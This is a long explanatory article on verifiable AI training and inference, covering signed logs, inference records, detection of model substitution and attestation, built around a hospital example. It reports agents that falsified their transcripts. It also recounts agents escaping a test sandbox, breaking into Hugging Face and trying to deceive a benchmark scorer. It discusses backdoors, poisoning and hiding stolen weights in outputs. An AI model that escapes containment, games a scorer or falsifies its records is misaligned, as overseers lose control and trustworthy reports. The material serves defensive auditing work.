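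Newer systems are faster. Liu and Sharma cite one that proves a training step for a 10-million-parameter model in less than a second, though they still consider this too slow. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a step for a 70-billion-parameter model could take nearly two hours, and 10,000 steps more than two years. This crude estimate ignores the much larger batches that such a model would need. Liu and Sharma also list in their references a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang whose title says that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training "is possible", so experts disagree about how far away this is.

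Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by having the trainer prove how well the finished model scores on test texts chosen by an auditor. The trainer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit them. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of the main components, not from a complete audit.

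zkLLMPoT proves a test result. It does not show what data the trainer used, even though its name is short for a proof of training. A backdoored model will pass unless the auditor happens to include the trigger in the test.

Full proofs of training would make it infeasible for a trainer to lie about the computation, but the trainer could still train on a poisoned dataset and produce a valid proof.

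### A platform that signs its own record

Having a third party run the training and vouch for it takes much less computation. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype platform that does this. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform trains the model in a closed environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software it used, and signs the result as an AI bill of materials. A verifier can then check a model against this record, as with a signed manifest, without trusting the developer.

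Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. In tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to every type of file in the record.

In return, developers give up the freedom to run their own code, because code running inside the platform could falsify the record. The prototype accepts only a few approved kinds of training, for classification and regression (predicting a number) on images and tables. The hospital could train a model there to sort X-rays into normal and abnormal, but it could not fine-tune the model that writes its reports.

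The verifier also has to trust whoever runs the platform. An operator can sign a false record, and so can an intruder who steals the signing key or breaks out of the closed environment. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Other projects, including Atlas and AICert, use hardware attestation so that users do not have to rely entirely on the operator, although researchers have found weaknesses in trusted hardware.

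As with a signed dataset, poisoned data gets through if the files are in a valid format, which Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne worry about secret loyalties as well as backdoors. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue an attacker's interests on its own initiative across many situations, so testers would have no trigger to look for. Banerjee and Aarne propose defences at every stage, from training to everyday use, and consider all of them underdeveloped.

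Some of Banerjee and Aarne's measures protect the model's files. Several people would have to approve a release, and someone independent would check that the deployed model matches the approved version. Afterwards, the operator would regularly compare the running model's hash with a reference hash, ideally with hardware support. During training there is no fixed reference hash, because the weights change at every step. They see promise in training runs that outsiders can repeat exactly, but say this needs more research.

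Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to filter poisoned text out of their data, and use the 250-document result to show how accurate a filter would have to be. Those documents contain about 287,000 tokens, at about 1,150 tokens each. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. An attacker who knows how the filter works could write text that passes it and would need far less, so they recommend keeping filters secret. They also suggest planting known bad samples to check that nobody has sabotaged the filter.

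Even a complete and truthful list of training data may not reveal that some of it is poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this kind of poisoning. They list detecting it as an open problem, along with tracing a known bad behaviour to the examples that caused it and building filters that work on trillions of tokens without discarding too much good data.

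They recommend examining the finished model's weights as well as its outputs, because this can often find backdoors that ordinary testing misses. Results from Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it will not find all of them.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend AI control, which means using a model while assuming somebody may have compromised it. An operator would restrict what the model can do, isolate it from other systems and monitor its outputs. In the hospital, a radiologist would check every draft before it reached a patient's file.

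They also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other. The hospital could have two models read each scan and look more closely wherever the models disagreed. This would help if one developer were dishonest, but it would help less if both models had been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

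## Keeping records of what a model was asked and what it did

Even with every check in place, the hospital may have to explain a bad draft long after the model produced it. Suppose a report from June 2026 fails to mention a patient's tumour, and two years later her lawyer asks why. The model may have missed it, somebody may have edited the draft, or the server may have been running an unapproved version of the model. To find out, the hospital needs an inference record, a stored account of that one use of the model.

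### What to write down

| Field | Question it helps an investigator answer |
|---|---|
| Input, exactly as the model received it | Did the scan or the request contain a trigger or a hidden instruction? |
| Output, exactly as the model produced it | Did the mistake come from the model or from a later edit? |
| Hashes of the weights, tokenizer, template and adapters | Was this the approved version, and which other reports came from it? |
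| Settings, software version and type of GPU | Was the model running under the conditions in which the hospital tested it? |
| Random seed | Can somebody repeat the random choice of tokens? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the system do besides writing text? |
| Retrieved documents | Did a false statement come from something the system looked up? |
| Time | Had the hospital already withdrawn this version? |
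| Identity of the person or program that made the request | Whose access might an attacker have used? |

Some of these are easy to record badly. A web page may change, so the hospital should keep the text of a retrieved document, not just its address. A label such as "version 2" doesn't distinguish the approved weights from a file that somebody substituted under the same name. Recording the seed doesn't guarantee the same answer on a second run, because rounding can still change it. If ten people share an account, its name won't show which of them made the request.

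### From a draft to a log entry

The record of the lawyer's report might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
number      48213
time        2026-06-03 09:14:07 UTC
requester   staff ID 2207, workstation 4
model       7c1e...   (weights, tokenizer, template, adapter)
settings    greedy decoding, server build 2.4.1, GPU type A
seed        none
input       93ab...   (prompt and scan)
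retrieved   5f02...   (the patient's report from 2024)
tool calls  e8d7...   (one search of the image archive)
output      1b6c...   (the draft)
```

The last four values are commitments, each made with its own random string, or salt. The data and the salts stay in the hospital's encrypted archive. A gateway, a program through which every request passes, could enter the record as follows:

1. Before the model runs, the gateway numbers the request and logs a commitment to the input.
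2. When the model finishes, the gateway archives the full data, fills in the record and signs it.
3. It adds the record to a Merkle-tree log and gets back an inclusion proof, which it attaches to the draft.
4. Witnesses outside the hospital countersign the log's next tree head.

In 2028 the hospital gives the lawyer the draft, its salt, the record and the proof. She hashes the draft with the salt, compares the result with 1b6c..., and checks that the record is in a log that the witnesses countersigned in June 2026. If somebody has since added a sentence about a tumour to the draft, the hashes will differ. She never sees another patient's data. Because each field has its own salt, the hospital can show her the draft without showing her everything the system retrieved.

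This convinces her that the record hasn't changed. But the model field contains whatever hash the server reported, so she needs other methods to confirm that the weights with that hash produced the draft.

### Outputs that never reach the log

If a doctor runs a copy of the model on another server, the request bypasses the gateway and leaves no gap in the log. Someone could also request a draft ten times and keep only the most convenient one. Logging each request before the model runs exposes this, because the other nine requests remain in the log.

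For outputs that bypass the gateway, the hospital can copy Certificate Transparency, where browsers reject certificates that lack a log operator's promise to include them. The hospital's archive of patient reports could reject any draft without a valid inclusion proof. An unlogged draft could still mislead a doctor who read it on a screen, but it could not enter the patient's file by the normal route.

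Comparing counts also helps find missing records. If the X-ray department took 412 scans on Tuesday and the log has 409 requests, somebody should look for the other three. The scan count has to come from a system that the gateway's administrator doesn't control.

That administrator works for the hospital, which may be under investigation and can program the gateway to record a false output or skip certain requests. An outside company could run the gateway instead, though the hospital would be paying it. If a vendor hosts the model, both sides can sign a record of each exchange and keep their own copies, so that neither can change its account alone. The patient could receive the inclusion proof with her report, so that the hospital could not later deny that the entry existed. None of these arrangements works if everyone involved agrees to lie.

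### Deleting a patient's data

Entries in an append-only log are meant to be permanent, but European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that cover some medical records. The usual solution is to keep readable personal data out of the log.

The salted hashes in the example do this. To erase the draft, the hospital deletes it from the archive together with its salt. The hash stays in the log, so the tree remains intact, but nobody can tell what it was a hash of. If the log held an unsalted hash of a ten-digit patient number, a computer that tries a billion hashes a second could find the number within ten seconds.

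Alternatively, the hospital can encrypt each patient's log entries with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to erase the patient's data. This works only if the hospital also destroys every backup of the key. The encrypted text stays in the log, so somebody who breaks the cipher decades later could still read it. Whether this text still counts as personal data is a legal question. Even if the rest of an entry is encrypted, a note that a certain doctor requested a report at 9:14 on a certain day may be enough to identify a patient, so the hospital may have to hide the time and the requester too.

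Erasure also destroys evidence. Once the salt is gone, the lawyer can't prove what the draft contained, and a hospital that wanted to hide a mistake could claim that a patient had asked for deletion. The hospital should log each erasure with its legal basis, suspend erasure during a dispute, and offer the patient a copy of the data and salts before erasing them.

### Records of a fixed size

The length of a log entry can itself give something away, since a long one may indicate imaging data or extensive clinical notes. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proposes records that are all the same size whatever they describe. For an event E, the software extracts k pieces of information, such as the input, the output, the model version and the policy in force. It hashes each piece separately and signs the list of hashes:

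```
f_i    = H(piece i of E)          for i = 0, ..., k−1
record = (f_0, f_1, ..., f_{k−1})
σ      = Sign(record)
```

A hash chain then links the records. Kao finds that 8 to 12 fields are enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. Kao also proves that forging a record for an event the software never signed requires either finding a hash collision or forging a signature.

In tests on a 16-core server, one thread produced 35,000 signed records a second and all the cores together produced 280,000. Kao calls this scaling nearly linear, although 16 cores gave only eight times the speed of one. Checking a record in a large batch took 6.1 microseconds on the processor and 2.5 on a mid-range GPU. These figures come from randomly generated events, and Kao works for a company that has applied for patents on parts of the implementation. Still, speed is clearly no obstacle for the hospital,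 since one thread could sign records for 200,000 reports, perhaps a year's work, in about six seconds.

The paper estimates that a million records take up a few gigabytes. That seems high, because 12 hashes of 32 bytes and a 64-byte signature come to 448 bytes, or less than half a gigabyte per million records. Only the evidence has a fixed size. The verifier needs the original event to check a record, so the hospital still has to store every prompt and draft. At 20 kB per report, 200,000 reports would add about 4 GB a year, which costs little to store. The scans are already in the image archive.

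Two of the paper's terms could mislead a buyer. The paper calls the fields "commitments", but the construction adds no salt, so the hospital has to put one in the event itself. Kao also proves "non-equivocation", meaning that two different sequences of records can't feasibly end in the same chain value, but a dishonest hospital could still show each auditor a different chain.

### When the record is also the next input

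An AI agent works in a loop. The program around the model sends it a task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a search of the archive. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the session's history and sends the whole history back to the model. This stored history is the model's only memory of the session between calls.

Altering an agent's history misleads whoever reads it later, as with any record, but it also changes what the agent does. Suppose a radiologist told the hospital's archive agent to *keep* all scans from before 2020, and an intruder changes this to *delete*. When the session resumes, the agent deletes the scans, and in the log it appears to be following the radiologist's instruction.

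Agents may also falsify the records of what they did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents under test had made their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. METR saw only small experiments of this kind.

The program around the model can protect the history by signing each turn together with the session's identifier, the turn's number and the hash of the previous turn. It checks the whole chain before each call to the model. An intruder without the key then can't edit, insert or reorder turns, or paste one in from another session. She can still remove the latest turns or restore an older copy of the session, because every remaining signature is valid. The agent might then repeat something it has already done, such as ordering a drug. To prevent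 this, the program has to keep the number and hash of the latest turn somewhere the intruder can't write.

Signatures also don't make the content of a turn safe. If the agent reads a document with hidden instructions, the program will correctly sign the document as something the agent read. If the agent gains control of the component that runs its commands, as METR describes, the program will sign a false result. An agent that can read the signing key can rewrite the whole record. The key should therefore be kept on a separate machine, and the signer should get its account of each command from a source the agent can't control.

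In a long session, the history can become too long for the model to take in. The program then replaces older turns with a summary, usually written by the model itself. Signing the summary shows who produced it but not that it is accurate, so the program should archive the original turns and put their hash in the summary's record.

Agent logs also take up a lot of storage if the program saves the complete input at every turn, because each input repeats all the earlier turns. For a session of 1,000 turns of 2,000 tokens each, that adds up to about a billion tokens, or roughly 4 GB of text. Saving each turn once, with a hash of what came before, takes about 8 MB and still allows anyone to rebuild every input.

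### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and several groups had to work out what happened from whatever records existed. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software flaws. OpenAI's August technical report says the agents escaped their isolated environment, found other people's credentials on the internet, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

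Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but the company could not identify whose agents were responsible. It later put the number at about 17,600 over four and a half days, in a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had reconstructed the actions from logs it retrieved while stopping the attack. The agents had left these logs on an outside server that they used as a base and fully controlled, so they could have altered them. Hugging Face checked the actions against records from its own systems, but that check can't cover actions that never touched those systems.

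The records were hard to read because the agents had compressed and encoded much of their traffic. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after it worked out the encoding. Several security tools also raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. OpenAI had a similar failure on 27 June, when an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a package server as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

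OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own incident, and its evidence included the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

METR had the fullest view of the agents. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack.

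Hugging Face, working mainly from the agents' commands, concluded that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, drawing on the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many agents already believed that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to deceive the scorer. METR's account seems better supported, though an agent's written reasoning is not a perfect guide to why it acts.

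METR also measured how complete its evidence was. It took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because resets had wiped it, so METR estimated that they covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also didn't record the times of individual actions, so METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

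About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands or results. All the cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or OpenAI means something narrower by "affected".

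The board's contents raise a similar doubt. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the system that held them, and OpenAI copied them on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages. If the server had sent a signed hash of its contents to an outside witness each hour, METR could have checked whether messages written before the agents gained access had been changed.

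METR's investigators could not repeat the events either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack (OpenAI, 2026). METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and read complete transcripts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Reading such records can cost more than storing them. METR had AI agents search the transcripts, using about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but acknowledged that it might have missed some.

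### Whether anyone had changed the hosted files

The hospital would first want to know whether somebody had altered the model it downloaded. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications), and that its own container images and software packages were "verified clean". It did not explain how it had checked. According to noze, the later timeline adds that the published images and packages matched their expected hashes. This check would detect tampering as long as the agents could not change the reference hashes.

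The public statements mention no such comparison for models and datasets. "No evidence of tampering" may still be well founded, since the company examined the agents' actions and reported that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmarks. But that depends on how complete the recovered logs are. A hospital that had recorded its model's hash before July, or had the publisher's signature, could check its copy without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

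noze reports that the review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes in the source code. OpenAI says that agents modified a private repository on 13 July and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change), which set off an automated program. Somebody then closed the request and deleted the branch. Both accounts can be true if the review looked only at what remained afterwards, because such a review would miss a change that had been made and then undone.

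Agents at OpenAI got the package server to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no sign that any other workload had run the substitute. A program would have accepted it if it requested the image by name, but not if it requested the image by its hash.

The public reports also changed as the investigations went on. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI added the limited use of four accounts on outside services to its report. It argues that a dated correction, unlike a silent edit, preserves what an organisation knew at the time.

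### Outputs that carry their own record

All these records stay with whoever keeps them, but a signed credential travels with the output. For example, an image generator can attach a C2PA manifest, as a camera can, and anyone who receives the file can then detect later edits without access to the generator's logs.

Removing a credential is much easier than forging one, because it takes no key or technical skill. The manifest normally sits in the file's metadata, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and any website or program that re-encodes pictures and discards metadata removes it. Many people will lose credentials this way without meaning to, so readers can infer almost nothing from a missing credential about whether an AI system made a picture. Text is even harder to label, because people copy the words without the file.

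A generator can also hide a watermark in the picture, with a number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. The watermark can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing may destroy it. Credentials work best where the recipient insists on them, as the hospital's archive can by rejecting unsigned reports. They are less useful on social media, where a reader can't reject every unsigned picture.

### What European law requires

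Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk, which include many medical devices, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

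Articles 19 and 26 require providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Six months would have been too short for the patient's lawyer, who asked after two years.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported that month. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The later date probably applies to the hospital.

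Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be as robust as is technically feasible, but the article does not require signed credentials. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the amendments gave providers of generators already on the market a few more months to add the marking.

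None of the four articles requires tamper-evidence or mentions hashes, signatures or outside witnesses. A database that its administrator can edit could satisfy the wording of Article 12. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A provider might protect its logs for that reason, but the article is not aimed at an operator who rewrites its own logs. Kao names the AI Act among the laws that fixed-size records would support. A hospital might adopt such records for that reason, but the Act does not require it to.

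## Checking that a stated model produced a stated output

A record that has stayed unchanged for two years may still have been false when the server wrote it. Suppose the hospital pays a vendor to run the model instead of running it itself. The vendor records that model A, the approved one, wrote a patient's draft. But the vendor could have sent the scan to a cheaper model B, either a smaller model or a heavily quantised copy of A, and still entered A's hash. The signature would be valid, and the log would preserve the false entry.

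This is called model substitution, and it isn't always fraud. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider may reroute requests because the right model is overloaded. Faults can do similar damage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its servers from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

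### Evidence from commercial services

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known proprietary models that often charge less than the developers or serve countries where the developers don't sell. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three popular ones, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent each endpoint questions designed to bring out differences between models, then used a fingerprinting program to compare the answers with those of known models. For 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than usual.

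On six endpoints whose true models the team knew, the program wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that a match is evidence of substitution but not proof. Some of the 11 failures make little sense as cost-cutting. One reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. These may be errors or unannounced upgrades. Other failures look worse, because "GPT-5" at two resellers answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

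Endpoints that the program identified correctly still performed much worse than the official model, and this result should worry a hospital most. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right. Through the three resellers it got about 37%, although the program recognised all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of them loosely. Hidden instructions or changed settings might explain the drop, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

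Better-known companies also serve altered models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 endpoints from nine commercial providers with Meta's published Llama weights and found that 11 produced measurably different text. The providers may have quantised the models, added watermarks or implemented a setting wrongly. A hospital can't infer from either study how likely its own vendor is to cheat, because both tested particular services at particular times.

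### What the text alone reveals

A customer usually sees only the text that comes back. Asking the model its name is of little use, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of several models from that of their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, or substitute a cheaper model in only a fraction of requests.

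*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect that last trick. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so the method works only for models she can run herself:

1. She sends 200 ordinary prompts to the service and runs the claimed model over each answer. At every token, the model gives a probability for the token that actually came next. The lower this probability, the higher the token's "surprisal".
2. She calculates how far each answer's total surprisal lies from what she would expect if the claimed model had written it.
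3. Honest providers use different sampling settings and hidden prompts, which tend to shift all the answers together. She corrects for this by finding the one temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is) that best centres the scores.
4. She counts the answers that still look odd, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The score in step 2 is

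```
z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)
```

where s_t is the surprisal of token t, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance it would have if the claimed model had chosen the token. An answer counts as odd if z is above 3 after the correction.

On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The substitution was simulated by mixing real answers from other models into text from the claimed one. The test never detected one older Qwen model that wrote a tenth of the answers when its developer's own platform served it with default settings, even with 400 requests. It detected the same model 69% of the time when a different provider served it, so the way a company serves a substitute can hide it.

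These audits are cheap (less than $0.16 in charges for 200 requests), but they test a whole service, and the patient's lawyer wants to know whether the claimed model produced one particular draft. To check that, someone can run the claimed model over the draft again, the vendor can supply a mathematical proof, or a chip can sign a statement about what it ran.

### Running the model again

A checker who asks the claimed model to write the draft again may get different words because of rounding. Two methods published in 2025 avoid this by feeding the prompt and the finished draft through the model together. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the draft's existing text, so an early difference doesn't change the text that later predictions depend on. This is also faster than writing the draft again, by three to five times according to Karvonen and colleagues, because the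 computer processes all the tokens in parallel.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations, the numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer:

1. While the model writes, the vendor's server looks at its last layer once every 32 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this layer holds 4,096 numbers per token. The server keeps the 128 largest and their positions.
2. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, and stores this with the record.
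3. The checker runs the claimed model over the prompt and draft and finds the 128 largest numbers herself.
4. She compares them with the vendor's. Each number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a fractional part. She rejects the record if more than 38 exponents differ or if the fractional parts are too far apart.

The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. Across different GPUs and software, unaltered runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and adding one to advertise a vitamin supplement caused at least 95. Substituting another model changed nearly all the exponents.

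Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests. But they chose the thresholds after studying error statistics from the same experiments, so the method may do worse on new models and hardware. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model whose training relied on text generated by computers that the organisers had no reason to trust. The organisers used TOPLOC to check batches of this text, and checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. The computers' owners didn't know which batches the organisers would check, and they received rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones.

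A vendor could still cheat by having cheap model B write the text, then running model A over it once and storing A's activations. The activations would pass the check, because they show only that A processed the text, not that A wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the vendor gains little, because it still has to run A. But by their figures, running A over finished text costs much less than having A write it, so the vendor could still save money.

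### Checking the choice of words

To close this gap, Karvonen and colleagues also check how the server picked each token. Many servers do this by giving every possible token a score, adding random noise generated from a seed, and taking the token with the highest total. A checker who knows the seed can recreate the same noise. If t* is the token in the draft and t̂ is the one she would have picked, she calculates

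```
gap = (score(t̂) + T·noise(t̂)) − (score(t*) + T·noise(t*))
```

where T is the temperature. Suppose her highest total is 7.60, for "mass", while the draft says "nodule", whose total is 7.59. The gap of 0.01 could easily be due to rounding. If the draft says "normal", with a total of 2.10, the gap is 5.50, which rounding would not explain. She averages the gaps over many tokens, because a cheaper model will often choose the same word as the real one.

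This method is called Token-DiFR. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test could almost perfectly distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original after 300 tokens, roughly the length of one report. Smaller changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's intermediate results were stored in 8 bits, for example. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and detected 4-bit models from just two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model generated the words.

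The checker also has to decide which differences are acceptable. Different but legitimate software caused deviations about as large as the 8-bit change in one of the three models tested. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main set of honest runs, and a hospital whose vendor used it might get false alarms. For the same model, the standard test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the checker used the same hardware and software as the vendor, but not when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs.

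The vendor also shouldn't choose the seed freely, or it could try many seeds and keep the draft it prefers. The hospital could choose the seed, or a rule could derive it from the request number. If the server always takes the most likely token, no seed is needed.

### How many records to check

If the checker selects each record with probability p, and k of the records are false, the probability that she selects at least one false record is

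```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If she samples 1% of records and 300 are false, the chance of selecting at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 30 false records it is 26%, and with one it is 1%. To have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of 30, she would need to check about 9.5% of all records.

This assumes that she recognises every false record she checks. If she recognises only half, her chance of catching at least one of the 300 falls to about 78%. Suppose the vendor writes 200,000 reports a year, 300 of them with the wrong model. A 1% sample contains 2,000 records, about three of them false. If the test also wrongly flags 1% of honest records, she will get about 20 false alarms. She should repeat the check on hardware like the vendor's before she accuses anyone.

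As with proof-of-learning, she should pick the sample at random, and only after the vendor has logged the records. Drafts that never reach the log can't appear in the sample.

### Stolen weights hidden in ordinary answers

The same kind of check can help protect a model from theft. An intruder who controls a company's inference server may want to steal the weights, but a terabyte file is hard to send out unnoticed. She can instead hide pieces of it in the answers to ordinary users. Wherever two words would fit equally well, she chooses one to encode a 0 or the other to encode a 1. An accomplice then collects the answers and reassembles the file.

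*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that logs every input, output and seed, and repeats a random sample of requests on an isolated server. Staff then investigate large discrepancies. Fixing the seed leaves an intruder little freedom to hide data in the outputs. At a position where the checker would accept n different tokens, the intruder can hide at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for two acceptable tokens and none for one. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token.

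For one model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an intruder could hide without detection to less than 0.5%. At a service that sends out about a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on what can leak undetected, not the share of thieves caught. The false-alarm rate is less clear because the abstract puts it below 10⁻² (1%), while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). A million checks would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

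The limit holds only if the intruder can't alter the log, predict the sample, tamper with the checking server or send data out another way. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly assume a tamper-evident, append-only log, so their defence depends on the kind of record-keeping the hospital needs for its reports.

### Proving the computation

Recomputation requires the weights, which a vendor of a proprietary model will not hand over. A zero-knowledge proof lets it keep them secret. To produce one, the vendor turns the model into an arithmetic circuit, a very long list of additions and multiplications:

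1. It converts the weights and activations into whole numbers, because these proof systems can't work with ordinary floating-point numbers. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.137 becomes 137.
2. It writes each layer as equations. If a layer multiplies inputs x by weights w, each output y has to satisfy y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... and so on.
3. Some functions in a language model are not sums or products. For these, the vendor can publish a table of inputs and outputs and prove that each pair it used is in the table.
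4. It commits to the weights and all the intermediate values, and then proves that they satisfy every equation.

A checker doesn't have to go through the equations one at a time, because a random test can cover many of them at once. Suppose someone claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C, and each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 69 billion individual products. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

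```
A·(B·r) = C·r
```

which takes about 50 million. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply similar random tests to committed values, so the checker never sees the matrices.

The vendor does far more work than the checker. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 300-token report would take about nine days.

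zkLLM, a system from 2024, reportedly takes 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to prove one run. Ong and colleagues instead describe the 986 seconds as the time to make a proof and the 803 seconds as the time to check it, and calculate that 2,000 tokens would take 23 days to prove and 18 more to verify. They appear to have misread the figures, since zkLLM's abstract says that it makes a proof in under 15 minutes, which fits 803 seconds but not 986. A vendor also has to commit to its weights only once per model, and could prove a single pass over the finished text instead of a separate run for each token.

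More recent figures are lower. Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds for the main components of their proof at 13 billion parameters. Even that is much longer than the model needs to process the text. The hospital could perhaps obtain a proof for a disputed report, but probably not for all 200,000 a year.

Converting to whole numbers also makes the circuit round differently from a GPU, so it may choose a different word from the one in the draft. To avoid this, the vendor would have to write its drafts with the circuit's arithmetic, which Ong and colleagues say lowers quality and rules out the fastest software. The proof refers only to the committed weights, so someone has to confirm that those weights belong to the approved model. If the vendor committed to B's weights and called them A, the proof would be valid even though B wrote the draft.

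### Attestation from the chip

A trusted execution environment is much faster, because the model runs almost normally and the hardware signs a statement about it. With a suitable server processor and GPU, it works roughly like this:

1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts, and hashes the software it loads there.
2. The GPU switches to a protected mode and signs a report on its own state with a key from the factory. The software in the virtual machine checks this report.
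3. The software loads the model, hashes the weights and compares the result with the approved hash.
4. The hospital's computer sends a random number. The processor includes it in a signed report, so the vendor can't reuse an old one.
5. The hospital checks that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hashes are the expected ones. Only then does it send the scan, encrypted so that only the virtual machine can read it.

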